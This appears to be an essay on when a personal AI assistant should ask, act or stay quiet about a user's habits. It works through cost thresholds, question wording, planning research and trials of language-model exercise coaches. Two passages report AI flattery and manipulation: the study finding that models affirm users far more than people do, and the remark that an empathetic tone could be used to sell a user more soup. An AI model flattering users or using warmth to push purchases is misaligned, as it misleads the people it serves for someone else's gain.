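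*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the rule in a general form. Its example was LookOut, an Outlook email add-on that estimated the probability that someone reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. Based on that probability and the likely costs and benefits, LookOut drafted the appointment, asked whether the person wanted one, or did nothing. Lecture slides by Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still present this as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted.

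Suppose the teacher's assistant could order ingredients so that he can cook. If he stands by his goal of cooking, this is worth 1. If he doesn't, it is worth −3, because he has paid for food he won't use and still has no dinner. Asking him first costs 0.2 for the interruption and, for now, always gets a true answer. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that he endorses the goal, the average results are:

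act: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

ask: p − 0.2

do nothing: 0

The formula for asking leaves out the loss of 3 because the assistant orders the food only if he says yes. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 20%, and acting beats asking when p is above about 93%. An assistant that can't ask should act when p is above 75%.

More generally, if a correct action gains G, a wrong one loses L and asking a question loses c, the assistant should ask when the probability that the action is correct is above c ÷ G, and act without asking when it is above 1 − c ÷ L. The table shows how the thresholds change when G stays at 1.

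| Situation | Loss if wrong | Cost of asking | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 0.2 | 20% | 93% |
| He can easily undo the action | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| He can hardly undo it at all | 10 | 0.2 | 20% | 98% |
| He has already answered two questions that evening | 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 83% |
| One answer covers ten Thursdays | 3 | 0.02 | 2% | 99% |

If a mistake does little enough harm, asking is never worthwhile. With a loss of 0.25, the two thresholds meet at 20%, and the assistant should act above that. An assistant can often make its mistakes less harmful by doing less. When LookOut couldn't determine the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likeliest week and left the rest to the user. The teacher's assistant could similarly put ingredients in his basket without paying for them.

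In this calculation, repeated interruptions make further questions more bothersome, which lowers the threshold for acting from 93% to 83%. An assistant that has already pestered the teacher therefore becomes readier to spend his money without asking. That is probably wrong in practice, because someone tired of interruptions is likely to resent a surprise delivery too. Horvitz similarly argues that unwanted help is more disruptive to people absorbed in another task. If the loss from an unwanted delivery doubles to 6, the threshold rises again to about 92%.

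Doing nothing may also do harm, since the habit will continue. Suppose the teacher loses 1 whenever he wants to cook and the assistant does nothing. Helping him then makes a difference of 2 instead of 1, so the assistant should ask when the probability is above 10%. The threshold for acting stays at 93%, because asking would also avoid the loss.

All these values are invented, and a real assistant would need a source for them. LookOut came with default values but let people change them or set the two thresholds directly. That seems right for habits too, since people differ in how much they mind being asked a question or wasting a bag of spinach.

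The probability is harder to get right, because the rule needs the probability that the teacher stands by the order, which may be lower than the probability that he places it. LookOut learned by watching which messages led people to open their calendars, and for scheduling, what people do is a fair guide to what they want. But an assistant that learned the same way could be 95% sure that the teacher will order soup and reorder it every week because 95% is above the 93% threshold. In the 2025 diary study, people had intended about 71% of the behaviour that habit triggered, and the share they would stand by may be lower. The assistant doesn't need a precise figure, though, because it should ask at any probability between 20% and 93%.

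### How to ask

Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so his scheduling assistant, LookOut, waited before offering help. If the person didn't respond, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

Timing matters even more for a habit. At seven on Thursday, the teacher is hungry and in the setting that triggers the order, so he will probably answer a question about dinner with "soup". Sunday afternoon is a better time to ask about his goals. However, Sheeran and Webb report that people who set goals when they are calm or full tend to underestimate how hunger will affect them later. On Sunday, the assistant should therefore describe a typical Thursday when it asks, for example by asking what he would like for dinner on evenings when he gets home late and tired.

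The wording should make each answer equally easy to give. "Do you still want to eat better?" invites a yes from almost anyone. The assistant could instead say: "You've ordered noodle soup on the last 13 Thursdays. Would you like to keep doing that, change it, or leave it for now?" This describes the habit without calling it a favourite or a failing. In the Lumière research, the human experts advising Excel users learned to begin their suggestions with conditional phrases like "if you are trying to do x". The same form works here because it doesn't assume that he wants to change.

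The assistant also has to stay neutral after the teacher answers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) describes a study in which 11 language models affirmed users 49% more than people did. Participants rated the more flattering answers higher and trusted them more. If an assistant praises the teacher for choosing to cook but only acknowledges a decision to keep the soup, he will soon learn which answer it favors.

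The assistant should store his answer with its date and scope, such as "wants to cook on Thursdays in term time, when at home; said on 6 September". It should also store an answer like "Leave it for now", because without a record that it had asked, it would ask him the same question every Sunday. When users ignored an offer of help, the Lumière prototype didn't repeat the offer until its best estimate of their needs had changed.

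### What a question cannot settle

The example assumed that people always answer correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, whatever the true answer is, asking is worth 1.2p − 0.5, and the assistant should ask only when p is between about 42% and 89%. The range shrinks at both ends because an answer that may be wrong is less useful both to an assistant with little reason to act and to one that is already fairly sure.

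People answer some questions much less reliably than others. They often struggle to say what they need or what motivates them, according to Zhao and colleagues, and the coffee drinkers in Mazar and Wood's study blamed tiredness for what was partly habit. An assistant should therefore hesitate to ask why someone does something. The teacher can say whether he wants to cook on Thursdays even if he doesn't know why he orders soup.

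Questions and suggestions can also change what people do. In the Lumière study, experts watched users' screens from another room and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. Users often took wrong advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the goal correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind. An assistant would make the same mistake if it asked "Shall we cook tonight?" and then recorded a home-cooked meal as proof that the user loves cooking.

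The size of the mistake depends on how persuasive the suggestion was. Suppose that, without prompting, 40% of people who endorse cooking would cook on a given evening, compared with 5% of people who don't endorse it. Seeing someone cook then makes the odds that they endorse it 8 times as high. If a suggestion raises those shares to 60% and 40%, seeing them cook makes the odds only 1.5 times as high.

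Language models can be persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons, so people do not simply do as they are told. But current models can easily give good-sounding reasons for either soup or cooking.

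Even encouragement can backfire. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which people were less likely to act on an intention tied to their sense of who they are when others noticed it, apparently because they felt they already had the identity they were aiming for. Telling the teacher after one curry that he is "becoming a real cook" might have this effect, although the research concerned notice from other people, and praise from software may have less effect.

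### Helping people act on what they intend

Even if the teacher says he wants to cook, he may not do it, as many people who intend to act don't. Psychologists have tested one remedy, the implementation intention or if–then plan, far more than most others. It names a situation and what the person will do in it: "If I come home on a Thursday, then I will put the rice on before I sit down." Like a habit, the plan ties an action to a cue in advance, which leaves less to decide in the moment.

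Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found that making a plan had an average effect of d = 0.65. On the usual bell-curve assumption, the average person who made a plan did better than about 74% of those who didn't. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, covered 642 tests and found smaller effects. According to the website The Behavioral Scientist, the average was 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behaviour. At 0.27, the average planner did better than about 61% of the comparison group.

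Even 0.27 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. One standard correction for this lowered the overall average only from 0.36 to 0.35, while another lowered it to 0.15. Researchers don't know which correction is closer to the truth. Still, the lower estimate was reliably above zero, and a plan takes a minute to make, so even a small benefit could easily justify making one.

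Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects when they took an explicit if–then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. The role of motivation is another reason to ask before helping. If the teacher only mentioned cooking to be polite, a plan will probably do little for him.

An assistant is well placed to help with the "if" part of a plan. It can see from its log that the teacher orders at about seven, at home, on Thursdays, but not whether the trigger is the time, the sofa or a notification from the restaurant. It could ask him what usually happens just before he orders. People can also plan to ignore a trigger, as in "If the restaurant sends me an offer, then I will ignore it." An assistant could go further and offer to turn off the notifications.

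Reminders help most clearly with actions that people need to take only once, such as getting a flu shot, rather than those they have to repeat, such as the teacher's cooking. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes an experiment in which 689,693 pharmacy customers could receive one of 22 kinds of text message about flu vaccination. It reports that the best approaches included sending more than one reminder and telling people that a flu shot was "waiting" for them.

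Reminders for repeated behaviour seem to work modestly better when they adapt to the person. *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* describes a trial with more than 13,000 Fitbit users. Some received messages from a system that continually adjusted them to each person's activity, while others received random or fixed messages. After one and two months, the first group walked 200–300 more steps a day than the others, or about two to three minutes more.

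Changing the setting can remove the need for a reminder. The pantry owner did this by keeping only small bags of Doritos in the house, and companies did it by enrolling employees in a savings plan automatically. The teacher's only difficulty may be that he has no onions. Sheeran and Webb list failure to prepare among the common reasons people don't act on their intentions, and an assistant can do most of the preparation. If the teacher agrees, it could have groceries delivered every Wednesday so that he has the ingredients by Thursday.

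### What happened in the gym

These methods are hard to compare because researchers usually test them on different people with different measures. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, recommend testing many treatments at once in one large sample and measuring the same objective outcome for each. In the best-known example, Milkman and colleagues (2021) studied 61,293 members of an American gym chain. *Megastudies*, a paper on vaccine hesitancy that reviews the method, reports that 30 scientists from 15 universities designed the study's 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise.

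The most successful programme offered members a small reward for returning after missing a planned workout. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* notes that it increased weekly visits by up to 27%, so someone who would have gone ten times might have gone nearly 13 times. The result fits the idea that a single slip does most damage when people take it as proof of failure. An assistant could also help people resume after a slip, without paying them. If the teacher orders soup on a Thursday when he had meant to cook, it could suggest a recipe for Friday without mentioning the soup.

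Most of the gain was temporary. For the great majority of the programmes, the researchers could no longer detect an effect once the four weeks were over, even though experts had designed the programmes and gym visits are easy to count. The four weeks of help may still have been useful, because the extra visits happened. But an assistant shouldn't assume it has built a habit just because someone did well while it was prompting them.

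### Trials of language-model coaches

A coach that can hold a conversation might do better than a text message, since it can discuss what went wrong and change the plan. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative trial so far. It tested an app that combined weekly exercise plans, notifications and a picture of a garden that grew as people completed their plans. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to a version with a language-model coach called Beebo and 28 to a version without a language model. Both groups used the app for four weeks while their watches recorded their activity.

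Both groups became more active. On average, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who met the guideline of 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%. But the coach gave no detectable advantage, though a study of 54 people would probably miss a small effect. The group without the coach improved more at first and then declined faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

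Since everyone had the app, the trial also can't show how much of the shared improvement the app caused. Participants were already considering or starting a change, received at least $126 each, and knew that researchers were watching, all of which could also have contributed. The coach seemed to affect how people thought about exercise. Belief that their current activity was good for them rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale among those who had Beebo, compared with 0.8 among the others. Beebo users also spent 5.6 times as long in the app. A company that judged the coach by engagement would have considered it a success, although it produced no measurable extra exercise.

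In interviews, participants mainly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them to their goals, and valued the chat for rearranging a plan when it rained or they felt unwell. Many liked that Beebo didn't judge them for missing a session. One complained that its suggestions to do less were "talking me out of doing the work", and another wanted it to push harder, as a paid trainer would. Because a gentle tone can help some users and hold others back, an assistant should ask how much pushing someone wants.

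Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked at tone more directly in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. For six weeks, 13 people used three WhatsApp exercise coaches that differed only in how much empathy they expressed. All three were built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Participants struggled to tell the coaches apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic coaches were associated with larger average increases in steps and a faster rise in participants' intention to follow the coach's advice.

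The study is only suggestive because it had 13 people and no group without a coach. If the result holds, warmth would also make people more willing to follow bad advice, so a delivery company could use a sympathetic tone to sell the teacher more soup.

Other evidence is more encouraging but less direct. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* reports that in a 2025 pilot trial by Oh and colleagues, with 36 participants, people who regularly used a generative AI chatbot were more physically active than a control group. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports a larger trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues, which compared an AI-led programme with human coaches for 368 adults who had prediabetes and were overweight. After 12 months, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a combined target for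 weight, activity or blood sugar.

*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* also reports that 64% of people finished the AI-led programme, compared with 50% for the human-led one, perhaps because an app is easier to fit into a week than scheduled classes. But the AI programme was an app that sent personalised notifications every day, so the trial is poor evidence about conversations with a language model. The app did about as well as human coaching, but the trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how many people would have met the target with neither.

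Potel and Kumashiro reviewed studies of AI coaching in health and education. They found fairly consistent short-term gains in physical activity and diet, but inconsistent evidence that these gains last. In one ten-week pilot, a simple digital coach increased people's activity, but the gains did not continue when people used it on their own. Potel and Kumashiro also found hardly any studies of people using general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude as coaches, though this is how most people are likely to encounter AI coaching.

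### A takeaway habit after a move

An architect has ordered takeaway every weekday evening for two years. She moves to a new city for a job and tells her assistant, "I want to start cooking."

In the first week, the assistant has about 500 old orders and one new statement that she wants to cook. The old orders don't show why she ordered in, and this week's orders are hardly evidence, since her pans may not have arrived yet. Suppose the assistant estimates an 85% chance that she stands by her wish to cook. With the losses in the table above, that estimate leads to different decisions for different actions.

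| Possible action | Loss if wrong | Act above | Decision at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show recipes before restaurants on her dinner screen | 0.5 | 60% | Do it, and tell her |
| Order a week's groceries | 3 | 93% | Ask first |
| Cancel a delivery membership she can't rejoin at the same price | 10 | 98% | Ask first |

The assistant should ask one question about several evenings at the weekend, when she isn't hungry: "You said you'd like to start cooking. Which weekday evenings, if any, would you like to cook, and what should I suggest when you're too tired?" The words "if any" let her change her mind without embarrassment. Her answer to the second half gives the assistant a plan for evenings when she is less keen than she was on Saturday. The assistant doesn't need to ask why she used to order in.

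Suppose she chooses Tuesdays and Thursdays, and wants takeaway when she gets home after eight. The assistant should store this in her own words, with the date, her new address and a note to check again in three months. It should keep the old orders as a record of her life in the previous city, and mark her usual weekday dinner as unknown except on the two evenings she chose.

It can then offer to have groceries delivered on Monday evening, once she has approved the list. It could also suggest an if–then plan, such as "If I get home before eight on a Tuesday or Thursday, then I will start cooking before I sit down." One reminder as she leaves work is probably enough.

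The assistant should immediately stop sending "Your usual?" at seven, and it should not pass on welcome offers from local restaurants unless she asks for them. People who have recently moved seem easier to influence than others, and she could form a new takeaway habit before she has unpacked her kitchen. The assistant also shouldn't treat a takeaway on Wednesday as a lapse, because she never said she would cook on Wednesdays.

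Three months later, she may be cooking on most Tuesdays and Thursdays. The assistant can then be more confident that she meant it, though it should give less weight to the evenings when it reminded her. She has cooked at most about 26 times, so cooking may not yet be automatic. The assistant could ask whether she still wants the reminders. If she doesn't, it could drop them for a fortnight and see whether she keeps cooking. The groceries should continue for as long as she wants them, because she will still need food even if cooking becomes a firm habit.

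The assistant can now learn more from her takeaways on the other three evenings than it could in the first week. She has a working kitchen and has shown that she can use it, so she may like having those evenings off from cooking. The takeaways could also be the start of a new habit. Before reordering these meals automatically, the assistant should ask her once whether she would like that, and for which evenings.

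Or she may not have cooked at all. As with people who intend to exercise, inaction is only weak evidence that she has dropped the goal, so the assistant should not decide that she was never serious. But if she is throwing the groceries away, it should pause the deliveries and ask, at another quiet moment, whether she wants to keep, change or drop the plan. If the new job keeps her at work until nine, cooking one meal on Sunday that lasts until Tuesday might suit her better than cooking on two evenings. If she doesn't answer, the assistant should stop prompting her and keep the old note with its date, in case she raises the subject again. If she says she has tried living with a kitchen and would rather have takeaway, it should record that as her present view and stop bringing up cooking.
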